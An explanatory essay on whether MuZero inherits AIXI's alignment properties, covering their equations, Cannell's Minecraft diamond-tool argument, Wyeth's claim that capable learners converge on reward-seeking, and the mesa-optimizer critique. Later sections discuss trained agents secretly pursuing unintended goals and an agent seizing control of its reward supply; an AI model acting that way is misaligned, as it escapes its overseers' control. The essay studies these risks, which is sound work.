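# AIXI as an Ideal Utility Maximizer, and Whether MuZero Inherits Its Alignment Properties

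## How AIXI and MuZero choose their actions

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that has unlimited computing power and always takes the action it expects to yield the most reward. MuZero is a working algorithm from DeepMind that learns a model of its environment and plans inside that model. Some researchers argue that if AIXI would faithfully pursue a goal its designers specified, a practical planner such as MuZero would do so too, only less well. Whether that follows depends on how each one uses its experience to choose its next action, and on where the goal enters that process.

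Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, developed AIXI in the early 2000s as a formal account of general intelligence. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's starting beliefs about its environment. No physical computer can run AIXI, but MuZero, which dates from 2019, runs on a large amount of ordinary data-centre hardware. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules.

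### Actions, observations and rewards

Both agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves its behaviour through numerical feedback. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the framework as a loop. In each cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ to its environment. The environment returns a perception, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image or a board position, and a reward $r_k$, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from the history of actions and perceptions.

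The agent's task is to maximize its *return*, the total reward it collects from now on. Hutter gives the agent a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles, so the return from cycle $k$ is $r_k + \dots + r_m$. In his example, the agent plays a series of chess games, making one move per cycle and receiving a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play very badly, because almost every move brings no immediate reward. An agent that maximizes the sum tries to win as many games as it can in its lifetime. Since the environment may be random, or the agent may be unsure how it works, the agent maximizes the *expected* return, an average over the possible futures weighted by their probability.

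If a task has no fixed end, the sum of rewards can grow without limit. A common remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, used $\gamma = 0.997$ for Atari and no discount for the board games. At 0.997, a reward about 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and an endless reward of 1 per step adds up to about 333. The discount is therefore part of what the agent pursues. For tasks without a fixed length, the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes, so a designer has to choose one.

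The *value* of a situation under a given policy is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write it as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $s$ the starting state. Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Hutter makes no such assumption for AIXI. The complete history plays the part of the state, with the result that every state occurs at most once in the agent's life and the agent can never learn about a state by returning to it. The word "value" also covers two different things. In AIXI's definition it means an exact expectation under the agent's beliefs. In MuZero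 it usually means the output of a neural network that estimates such an expectation.

### Reward and utility

A reward is a number that the agent receives as part of its input. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes or histories, whether or not the agent receives a reward. The literature on AIXI tends to equate the two, because Hutter defines the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. By that definition, AIXI is an ideal utility maximizer, but it has no utility function over the world. Its definition doesn't refer to anything outside the agent's input, such as checkmates or human welfare, and a reward of 1 counts the same whatever caused it.

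*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more general formula, in which an agent has a utility function $u(h)$ over the history $h$ of its interaction with the environment. Hutter's agent is the special case in which $u(h)$ is the reward from the latest step. Later papers construct versions of AIXI with other choices of $u$.

Suppose a person presses a button to give a chess-playing agent a reward of 1 for each win. A utility function could score a history by the number of games the agent won, while the sum of rewards scores it by the number of button presses. As long as the person is honest and attentive, the two rank every policy the same way, and nobody watching the agent play could tell which one it was maximizing. They differ only over histories in which the button is pressed without a win or a win goes unrewarded.

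Hutter chose the reward channel deliberately. He expected that humans would eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and wrote that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The designers control a reward signal instead of writing a goal into the agent, and the agent has to learn from experience what raises the signal. MuZero has the same arrangement, except that a game program supplies the reward, which is $-1$, 0 or $+1$ at the end of a board game, or points during play in Atari. In such settings there is little scope for the reward to differ from the outcome the designers care about.

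### AIXI's equation

Hutter begins with the easy case, in which the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment. The best policy is then simply the one with the highest expected return, and finding it is a matter of computation. An agent in an unfamiliar world has no such knowledge. AIXI fills the gap with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could produce. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line. With $e_i$ as shorthand for the perception in cycle $i$, that is, for $o_i$ and $r_i$ together, it reads:

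$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\,\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program), $q$ is a program for $U$, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

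The last sum runs over programs, each of which is a hypothesis about the environment. A program takes a sequence of actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the sequence $e_1 \dots e_m$. The part of that sequence up to cycle $k-1$ has actually happened, and the rest is one imagined future. A program whose output differs from the past at any point is permanently excluded. AIXI learns only through this exclusion; it adjusts no parameters, and the remaining programs keep their weights relative to one another. Because the programs output rewards as well as observations, each is also a hypothesis about which actions lead to reward.

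Every surviving program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1024 of its weight. This weighting is called the universal prior and goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Hutter presents it as a compromise between Epicurus's maxim to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's maxim to prefer the simplest. The programs are all deterministic, but a mixture of them can represent any random environment that a computer could simulate.

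The term in square brackets is the total reward in the imagined future. Multiplying it by the weight of the programs that predict this future gives the future's contribution to the expected return.

AIXI plans by alternating maxima and sums. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. Because they alternate, the action in cycle $k+1$ can depend on what the agent sees in cycle $k$, so the agent compares contingent plans. A single maximum over complete lists of actions would be enough if the agent had to commit to every action in advance. Chess programs use a similar scheme called minimax, which assumes the opponent's worst reply instead of taking an average. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives the next perception and repeats the calculation.

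Even with a known environment, this takes a lot of computation. Two actions and four possible perceptions per cycle give $8^{10}$, or about a billion, futures over ten cycles. The sum over programs is even harder to compute, because it has infinitely many terms and some programs run forever, with no general method of identifying which. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. The length of a program also depends on the machine $U$ it is written for, though Hutter treats this dependence as slight.

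### A choice between two actions

A small invented case shows the formula at work. Suppose that after some history only two programs survive, one of 3 bits and one of 5, and that one cycle remains. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 0.125$ and $2^{-5} = 0.03125$. Dividing each by the total, 0.15625, gives posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Now let action A pay 1 under the first program and 0 under the second, and let action B pay 0.6 under both. The expected reward is

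$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8 \text{ for A}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.6 \text{ for B},$$

and AIXI picks A. The division by 0.15625 is a convenience that the equation omits, since it scales both sides equally.

If the second program is the true one, A yields no reward and B would have been the better choice. AIXI's choice of A is still Bayes-optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected reward given the agent's beliefs. The rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 are predictions output by the two programs, and the calculation uses no goal apart from them.

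A longer horizon can lead AIXI to explore. If B instead gives a reward of 0.9 under both programs, AIXI prefers B with one cycle left, since A's expected reward is only 0.8. With three cycles left, playing B throughout yields 2.7. Starting with A is riskier, but the outcome reveals which program is true. With probability 0.8 the reward is 1, and the agent keeps playing A for a total of 3. With probability 0.2 the reward is 0, which rules out the first program, and the agent switches to B for a total of 1.8. The average is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1.8 = 2.76$, so AIXI starts with A. (With two cycles left, starting with A averages 1.78 and playing B yields 1.8, so AIXI still chooses B.) This exploration requires no added curiosity bonus. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI explores exactly when it believes the information will raise its later reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

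### From the definition to a program

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as the "gold standard" at which practical general-purpose programs should aim, much as chess programs aim at perfect minimax play. It is less clear how to get closer to it. Hutter's reduced version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. Its computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, so increasing the maximum program length by one bit doubles the time. By 2012, a practical approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error. Hutter said it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn the hundreds of other 1980s arcade games in the same way.

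MuZero came close to that seven years later, though it was not the first algorithm to learn Atari games and its developers trained a separate copy for each game. It did not descend from AIXI. In *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) trace it to AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to defeat humans at Go, and AlphaZero, which two years later learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch.

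AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of each game's rules, which it used to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of the game. MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned model. It still receives the list of legal moves for the current position, but when it looks ahead, it relies only on its own predictions.

### MuZero's three networks

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks that share one training process.

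The *representation* network $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, which is an array of numbers. In Go the input is the last 8 board positions. In chess it is the last 100 positions, because some draws depend on repetition and on the number of moves without progress. In Atari it is the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them.

The *dynamics* network $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$. MuZero can apply $g$ repeatedly to follow an imagined sequence of actions of any length. The network is deterministic, so a given state and action always lead to the same next state, and MuZero does not sum over possible perceptions as AIXI does.

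The *prediction* network $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$. The policy $\mathbf{p}^k$, called the policy prior, gives each action a probability, as a quick guess at what a good player would do. The value $v^k$ estimates the return from that point on.

MuZero's hidden state serves only to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, a property that the paper connects with value equivalence. The hidden state need not resemble a board or a screen, or correspond to the true state of the game, and MuZero has no component that turns it back into an image. As the paper puts it, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make for the best planning.

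### The search

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. The root of the tree is $s^0$, the hidden state for the current situation. The search repeats the same routine, called a simulation, 800 times per move in the board games and 50 times in Atari.

A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every state $s$ it follows the action with the highest score under the rule

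$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \left( c_1 + \log \frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2} \right) \right].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return from earlier simulations that took action $a$ in this state, $P(s,a)$ is the policy prior, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action. The first term favours actions that have led to high returns, while the second favours actions with a high prior and shrinks as an action's visits accumulate. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. Because $c_2$ is so large, the logarithm adds only about 0.04 even after 800 visits, so the last bracket is nearly constant.

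MuZero's policy prior can stop the search from trying a move at all. Suppose the prior gives a move a probability of 0.01, and the search has visited the alternatives 800 times without trying it. $Q$ for an untried move starts at 0, so the move's score is $0.01 \times \sqrt{800} \times 1.29$, or about 0.36. If the alternatives have average values near 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, the search won't try the move, however good it is. During training, MuZero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the prior at the root. AIXI's equation has no such filter and evaluates every action to the end of the agent's life.

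When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, MuZero calls the dynamics network once to create a new state and the prediction network once to obtain its value and policy prior. It then passes the result back up the path. For a new state $l$ steps below the root, the estimated return from the root is

$$G^0 = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l,$$

and each action along the way updates its average $Q$ with the corresponding sum from its own position. If a three-step path has predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and ends in a state with an estimated value of 10, then $G^0$ is $0.997 + 0.991 \times 10$, or about 10.9. Over nine tenths of that figure is the value network's opinion of a state that exists only inside the model. Because Atari scores have no natural ceiling, MuZero also rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values that the tree has produced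 so far.

After the last simulation MuZero chooses by visit counts. The probability of action $a$ is

$$\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice leans towards the most visited action. In Atari training $T$ was 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the remainder. If two actions have 30 and 20 visits, the first has a probability of 60 per cent at $T = 1$, 69 per cent at 0.5 and 84 per cent at 0.25. Early in training, then, the agent often takes what its search considers the second-best action, and so gathers experience that it would otherwise miss. This does part of the work that exploration does in AIXI, but by chance. The search does not calculate what the agent stands to learn.

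Tree search of this kind converges to the optimal policy, or to minimax play in two-player games, as the number of simulations grows. For MuZero, that would mean optimal play in the learned model, which is a weaker guarantee than optimal play in the game.

### What the networks learn from

MuZero's training data come from its own play. The latest version of the networks, refreshed every 1,000 training steps, plays games with the search switched on and stores them in a buffer, which for the board games holds the most recent million. Training picks a position from a stored game, feeds it to the representation network and then unrolls the dynamics network for $K = 5$ steps along the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the three predictions with three targets. The total loss for parameters $\theta$ is

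$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ L_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) + L_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + L_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}^k, \pi_{t+k}) \right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

in which each $L$ measures how far a prediction lies from its target, and the last term discourages large parameters.

The target for the predicted reward is $u$, the reward the environment actually gave at that step. Board games give no reward before the end, and the developers omit the reward-prediction term for them.

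The target $z$ for the value is the final result in a board game. Atari games can last for 108,000 frames, or half an hour, and waiting for the end would be impractical. The target there is the sum of the next ten real rewards plus the value that the search estimated ten steps later:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10} \nu_{t+10}.$$

Discounting shrinks that later estimate by only about 3%, since $0.997^{10}$ is about 0.97. The value network in Atari therefore learns largely from the system's own estimates, and real rewards correct them ten steps at a time.

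The policy is trained to match $\pi$, the distribution of visit counts from the search at that position. The search normally plays better than the raw policy prior, so the prior improves by imitating it, which in turn improves the next round of searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned an effective policy for Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions.

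MuZero therefore uses the environment's reward in two ways, both during training. The reward is the target for predicted rewards and part of the value target. When the trained system chooses a move, it adds up $r^k$ and $v^k$, which its networks supply. AIXI also plans with predicted rewards, but it uses every reward it receives to test its hypotheses throughout its lifetime.

### Results and successors

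Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for a million steps on each game. In Go it slightly exceeded AlphaZero, which was given the rules, while using less computation per position. In chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero's superhuman level. Atari researchers report scores on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester is 100 per cent. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041 per cent and its mean was 4,999 per cent. R2D2, the best earlier system, learned without a model and had a median of 1,921 per cent and a mean of 4,025 per cent. MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that re-runs the search on old games to get fresh targets, reached a median of 731 per cent with a hundredth of the experience.

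Despite these averages, MuZero failed completely on some games. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and 0.4 on Venture, where the tester scored 1,188. Both games require a long stretch of play before the player earns any reward, and sampling actions from visit counts seems to be a poor way of finding rewards that the system has never encountered.

Planning also helped more in some games than in others. In Go, the trained system kept improving as the developers raised its search time to ten seconds per move, a hundred times what it had in training. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it followed the policy prior with no real search. The developers suspect the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

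Later algorithms address several of MuZero's original limitations. The *'MuZero' directory*, an online index of the literature, lists MuZero Unplugged (2021), which learns from recorded data as well as live play; Stochastic MuZero (2022), which handles environments with chance events; and a 2022 application to video compression. It also lists a 2022 method by Danihelka and colleagues that changes how the search improves the policy. According to He and colleagues, this method plays Go strongly with as few as two or four simulations per move. The index has fewer entries after 2022, and its only one from 2025, DiscoRL, is about discovering new reinforcement learning algorithms rather than extending MuZero. Other work analyzes MuZero itself, including that of He and colleagues and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), which tries to interpret what the learned model represents.

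By 2026 most AI effort had shifted to very large models that first learn to predict text and other data and are then trained further, often by reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues think such models could also lead to AIXI, if a sufficiently general predictor replaced the mixture over programs and explicit search and planning were added on top. They consider it an open question how far present-day agents already fit that description.

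## The case that MuZero keeps the goal AIXI is given

Two independent arguments support the view that a practical planner would pursue its goal as faithfully as AIXI, though less competently. The first, about design, is that if the designers write the goal by hand and keep it separate from everything the agent learns, mistakes in the learned parts can't change it. The second, about training, is that as reinforcement learners become more capable, they come to behave like AIXI, which pursues only reward.

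### Diamond tools in Minecraft

The argument from design comes from a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where much informal work on AI alignment appears. Jake Cannell had posted *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) there. (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".) The post proposes to align AI by improving on the brain's mechanisms for empathy and altruism, and to test the resulting agents in simulated worlds. In this scheme, an agent learns to predict what others value, and its designers connect those predictions to its "utility function module".

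A commenter objected that they didn't know how to build an agent with a clear utility function module, or how to make any agent robustly pursue a given concept. They mentioned the diamond maximizer problem, a puzzle about how to design an agent that would create as much diamond as possible in the real world. Cannell answered with an easier task, set in the video game Minecraft, where players mine materials and craft them into tools. His recipe has three steps:

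1. Train the world model of a MuZero-like agent until it matches the game's own simulation.
2. Find where the model represents diamond tools, and write a simple function that counts how many the agent has accumulated.
3. Replace the usual game score with this function and train the full agent on it.

Cannell gave no equations, but the recipe fits MuZero's machinery easily. Let $d(s)$ be the number of diamond tools in a predicted state $s$. The reward for step $k$ of an imagined sequence can then be the increase in that number,

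$$r^k = d(s^k) - d(s^{k-1}).$$

Without discounting, the rewards along a path of $n$ steps add up to $d(s^n) - d(s^0)$, the number of tools gained. In standard MuZero, the dynamics network learns to predict the reward $r^k$ that the environment will give. Here, a fixed function computes $r^k$ from the predicted state.

Cannell then suggested that AIXI could replace MuZero in the last step, and that it "would obviously then correctly maximize the correct aligned utility function". He called MuZero "a more practical approximation of that". He must have meant a version of AIXI with a utility function, not Hutter's original. The perfect model also makes AIXI's mixture of programs unnecessary, which reduces the problem to Hutter's easy case of a known environment.

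### The premises

Cannell's argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has three separate components: a world model, a planner and a utility function.
2. The world model predicts the environment perfectly.
3. The designers write the utility function by hand, and it scores exactly what they want.
4. A planner with unlimited computation finds the actions that score highest under that function, as AIXI would.
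5. MuZero's planner approximates the unlimited one. It may miss the best plan, but it ranks the plans it considers by the same function.
6. Therefore MuZero pursues the goal its designers specified, though less effectively than AIXI.

Cannell assumes that the agent learns the world model perfectly and that the utility function involves no learning at all. His conclusion that the learning components "can not possibly cause any problems" follows almost immediately from these assumptions, but they are the parts that would be hardest to achieve.

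A perfect model is a large assumption even for a video game. MuZero's ordinary training doesn't aim to produce one, and a model trained on a score unrelated to diamond tools could leave them out. Cannell's method requires training the model to reproduce the whole game and then finding the diamond tools in the resulting arrays of numbers. He thinks finding them is easy in Minecraft because a model equivalent to the game's code would represent the tools as clearly as the code does. But two programs can produce identical output while storing their information quite differently.

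The premise that MuZero ranks plans by the designers' function is also open to doubt. Cannell says the planner can learn estimates of action and value "for efficiency" but doesn't require them. Without them, it would have to follow every plan to its end, as AIXI does. Any version that people could run would stop its search early and use a value network to estimate how many diamond tools will follow, as MuZero does with its own rewards. It would then rank plans partly by $d$ and partly by a learned estimate of future $d$.

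### Three sources of error

Cannell accepted that nobody will have a perfect model of the real world. He listed three possible sources of error outside the simulation: an imperfect world model, imperfect planning due to limited computation, and an imperfect utility function. His main claim was that the first two, which he regarded as inevitable, "don't necessarily bias for strong optimization towards the wrong utility function".

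An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the agent can choose among three plans. Digging a deep mine would yield three diamond tools, trading with villagers would yield two, and collecting light blue wool would yield none. With an accurate model and a complete search, the agent digs. If the model wrongly predicts only one tool from the mine, the agent trades and gets two. The same happens if the search runs out of time before it considers the mine. In both cases the agent gets one fewer tool than it could have, but it still chose the plan that it expected to produce the most tools.

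Now suppose the model and the search work well, but the counting function counts every light blue object as a diamond tool, because diamond tools in Minecraft are light blue. A plan that collects 50 blocks of light blue wool scores 50, and the agent ends up with no tools. A better model or a longer search would fix the earlier mistakes, but here it would only help the agent find more wool. Cannell claims that errors in the model and the planner waste effort, and that only an error in the utility function directs effort at the wrong thing.

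He supported it with the examples of humans and existing deep learning agents, which act effectively with imperfect models. He argued that anyone who thinks an imperfect model ruins the pursuit of a goal has to explain how people steer the future. He made a similar point about agents that learn in simulation and then work in reality. The transfer succeeds if the simulation is accurate enough, and in his view simulation quality isn't what holds back self-driving cars. These examples are good evidence that agents with imperfect models can be competent, but weaker evidence that they keep the goals they are given, because humans have no written utility function to compare with what they end up pursuing.

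Cannell also made both a weaker and a stronger claim. He wrote that errors in the model and the planner don't *necessarily* lead to strong optimization of a wrong utility, then added in brackets that "they can't really". The weaker claim allows exceptions, so he needs the stronger one to show that MuZero inherits AIXI's faithfulness in general, and he offered no proof of it. The learned value estimate complicates his classification. If a value network overrates light blue wool, the fault lies in the planner, since the counting function is still correct. The agent still collects wool, at least until its search is deep enough to reveal that no diamond tools follow. Experiments can test how often planner errors have this effect and whether more search corrects it.

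### One system or two

The commenter imagined one AI that would predict the world and contain the concept of a diamond, and a second, produced by training, that was meant to pursue the first one's predictions. The commenter saw no reason to trust that the second AI's goal would match its training signal, and warned that it might be a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that searches for ways to achieve its own objective.

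Cannell replied that there is "just one AI, built out of several components". In his design, the utility function is a component that the planner uses whenever it chooses an action. The model in the first step isn't an agent and has no goals, since it only does what the Minecraft code does. He asked where a mesa-optimizer would come from in such a system, and complained that without a mechanism the same objection would count against any AI, including a perfectly aligned one.

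The reply is convincing for an agent that plans with the fixed function $d$ alone. But the recipe ends with training the full agent, whose value and policy networks use the counts from $d$ as their training targets. This makes $d$ a training signal as well as a component of the agent, and the commenter's doubts apply to the training signal.

The commenter granted that if a system can predict some feature of the world well, and its designers can extract that prediction, they have made a lot of progress on *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying the right objective. But the commenter thought that *inner alignment*, the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the objective used to train it, remained unsolved. Cannell accepted that an agent moved to a new environment would have to go through all the steps again. The commenter, however, was thinking of an agent that learns new domains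 by itself, with nobody to locate the diamonds for it each time.

If Cannell is right, designers could give such an agent any goal that they can write as a function of a good world model. The agent would pursue that goal at every level of skill, so designers could learn something about how a stronger version would behave by watching a weaker one. The result would apply only to agents with a separate, fixed utility function, but such agents are still of practical interest. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* responds to prominent AI researchers who expect powerful AI to consist of reinforcement learning agents more like MuZero than language models. According to the essay, these researchers also believe they know roughly how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. The essay accepts their forecast but strongly disputes their solution.

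### Convergence on AIXI

The argument from training does not need a hand-written utility function. AIXI Labs, a safety research organization that announced its launch in July 2026, studies variants of AIXI to identify risks and safety measures that apply to real systems. Its founders believe that reinforcement learners approach some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, provided they plan over long horizons and keep learning while in use.

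They call this a motivating claim that "needs to be made more rigorous", and say they are unsure how agents would approach AIXI and how closely. Their open questions include how agents that are part of the world they model should reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computation and model size affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses. They also ask how to turn the universal prior into a proper probability distribution, since its weights can add up to less than one, and whether some other predictor is better than Solomonoff's. The last two questions concern the ideal itself, so the point on which agents are supposed to converge is not completely settled.

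Cole Wyeth, a member of the group and a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo advised by Hutter, gives the fullest version of the reasoning in a discussion under his post *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* (2026). A reader had complained there that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment" because its definition assumes that the agent has the objective its designers chose.

Today's trained networks generally don't receive rewards as they work. As with MuZero, rewards shape their parameters during training and then stop. Wyeth expects companies to run future systems on tasks that last for weeks and to keep updating them along the way, with rewards for success. A competent system could probably tell from the updates how well it was doing, and developers might also include the rewards in its input. It would then be in much the same position as AIXI, receiving a stream of rewards and having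 a strong incentive to increase it.

He then argues that training would have pushed such a system to pursue reward, and almost nothing else, across a very wide range of tasks and through several changes of conditions. Wyeth argues that neural networks are worrying only because they generalize well, and that to the extent they do, they should in the limit generalize somewhat like AIXI. A system could instead pursue reward until 2027 and then switch to another goal. Wyeth calls such a change "grue-like", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word for things that are green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. He asks why a new date that can overturn what the system learned about its objective wouldn't also break its capabilities. A system that lost its skills along with its goal would be much less dangerous.

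AIXI's prior makes part of this intuition precise. Suppose one program rewards helping the user, and a second is identical until some future date, when it reverses the rule. If the date and the reversal take 20 extra bits to write, the second program has $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. Both programs fit all the evidence before that date, so the ratio stays the same until then, and the reversal has little influence on AIXI's choices unless a great deal of reward is at stake.

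For AIXI, however, these are competing beliefs about what produces reward, and the aim of maximizing reward is fixed by definition, whereas a trained network's aim is not. The argument applies to a trained network only if training favours simple *objectives*, much as AIXI's prior favours simple hypotheses, and if reward is simpler than any other objective that leads to equally good results in training. Wyeth doesn't show either. He also points out that if AIXI's prior gives a malign hypothesis too much weight, AIXI may persistently hold a deranged belief about how it earns reward. Its behaviour could then look a lot like goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions.

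Wyeth describes three ways in which a system might stop pursuing reward as it became superintelligent. Rewards might no longer update the system once it was deployed, so that whatever it had optimized in training stopped making sense. The system might reflect on itself in a new way, perhaps realize that rewards are just another part of the physical world, and stop caring about them. Or it might always have preferred a proxy that closely matched reward until circumstances changed. Discussions with Michael Cohen, who has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting, led Wyeth to take the last two possibilities less seriously, especially the proxy. Cohen doubts that inner misalignment is a likely problem for highly advanced agents. Wyeth, more tentatively, suggests that a superintelligence may have to generalize so well that it is aligned to reward by default, but he adds "I don't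 know" and warns against proceeding as if there were no problem.

A reader of AIXI Labs' announcement objected that, although someone could plausibly define a sequence of ever more powerful agents that converges to AIXI, there is little reason to think that the systems companies train in practice form such a sequence. Developers use reward to elicit the behaviour they want, so a method that produced agents indifferent to this purpose would be of little use to them. They may keep using short training episodes and a fairly secure reward channel because doing so avoids producing such agents.

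The convergence argument fits MuZero poorly. Each copy learns a single, fairly short game and then stops learning, so it never encounters the variety of tasks that is supposed to make pursuing reward the natural generalization. Wyeth's argument is about much more general successors. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), he says that models probably rely on context-dependent heuristics on very short tasks. He expects the incentive to explore and plan towards reward to grow as training covers longer and more diverse tasks, and he knows of no way to build superintelligence without such training.

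If the convergence argument is right, very capable agents pursue reward, whatever their designers meant it to represent. Cannell's argument, if right, means that designers can choose as the goal diamond tools or anything else they can define. Wyeth doesn't consider convergence good news, because an agent that faithfully maximizes reward has a reason to seize control of the process that supplies it. He also wouldn't be reassured if training produced an agent that had some stranger goal and performed just as well.

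Wyeth also cautions that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems "at best" in the limit. He hopes to transfer only guarantees that still hold when a real system differs from the ideal by some constant factor, and he thinks differences of that size would probably spoil an attempt to give an AI human values.

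## The case that training on a reward does not fix an agent's goal

AIXI maximizes reward because the sum of future rewards is a term in Hutter's equation. Replacing that term immediately changes the agent's objective to whatever the new term specifies. A neural network has no such term. Its developers choose a reward, and a learning algorithm uses it to adjust the network's parameters. After training, the parameters alone determine how the network responds to its inputs. Critics argue that this process can produce a network that scores well in training but pursues something else afterwards.

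### Training signals and utility functions

The commenter who questioned Cannell's Minecraft recipe thought Cannell was treating a training signal as if it were a utility function. An agent uses a utility function to compare plans, whereas a training signal changes the agent from outside after it has acted. The commenter accepted that a different signal would affect the trained system's goals in some way, but denied that choosing a signal writes an objective into the system. They expected the difference to matter a great deal in a very intelligent system, and said they had no clear idea how a trained system's goals are represented inside it or how they direct its behaviour.

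Cannell and the commenter tested their disagreement on a thought experiment in which a superintelligent predictor can estimate how many diamonds would result from running any piece of code. Designers could search for the code with the highest estimate, and both agreed that this should work. The commenter pointed out that the designers still wouldn't know how that code represented diamonds or aimed at them. Cannell answered that the designers would then be trusting the predictor instead of the code, and the commenter agreed.

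The imaginary predictor considers everything the code would ever do. Real training scores an agent only in the situations that come up, so a high score is much weaker evidence of what the agent will do elsewhere.

### Optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the standard vocabulary for this worry. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. The learning algorithm that adjusts a network is an optimizer, called the *base optimizer*. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*. The *base objective* is the standard used to score the network in training,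 usually expected return in reinforcement learning, and the *mesa-objective* is the standard the network uses in its own search.

They summarize the relationship in two lines, for a network with parameters $\theta$ and policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

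Training selects $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy scores on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects that selection only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score.

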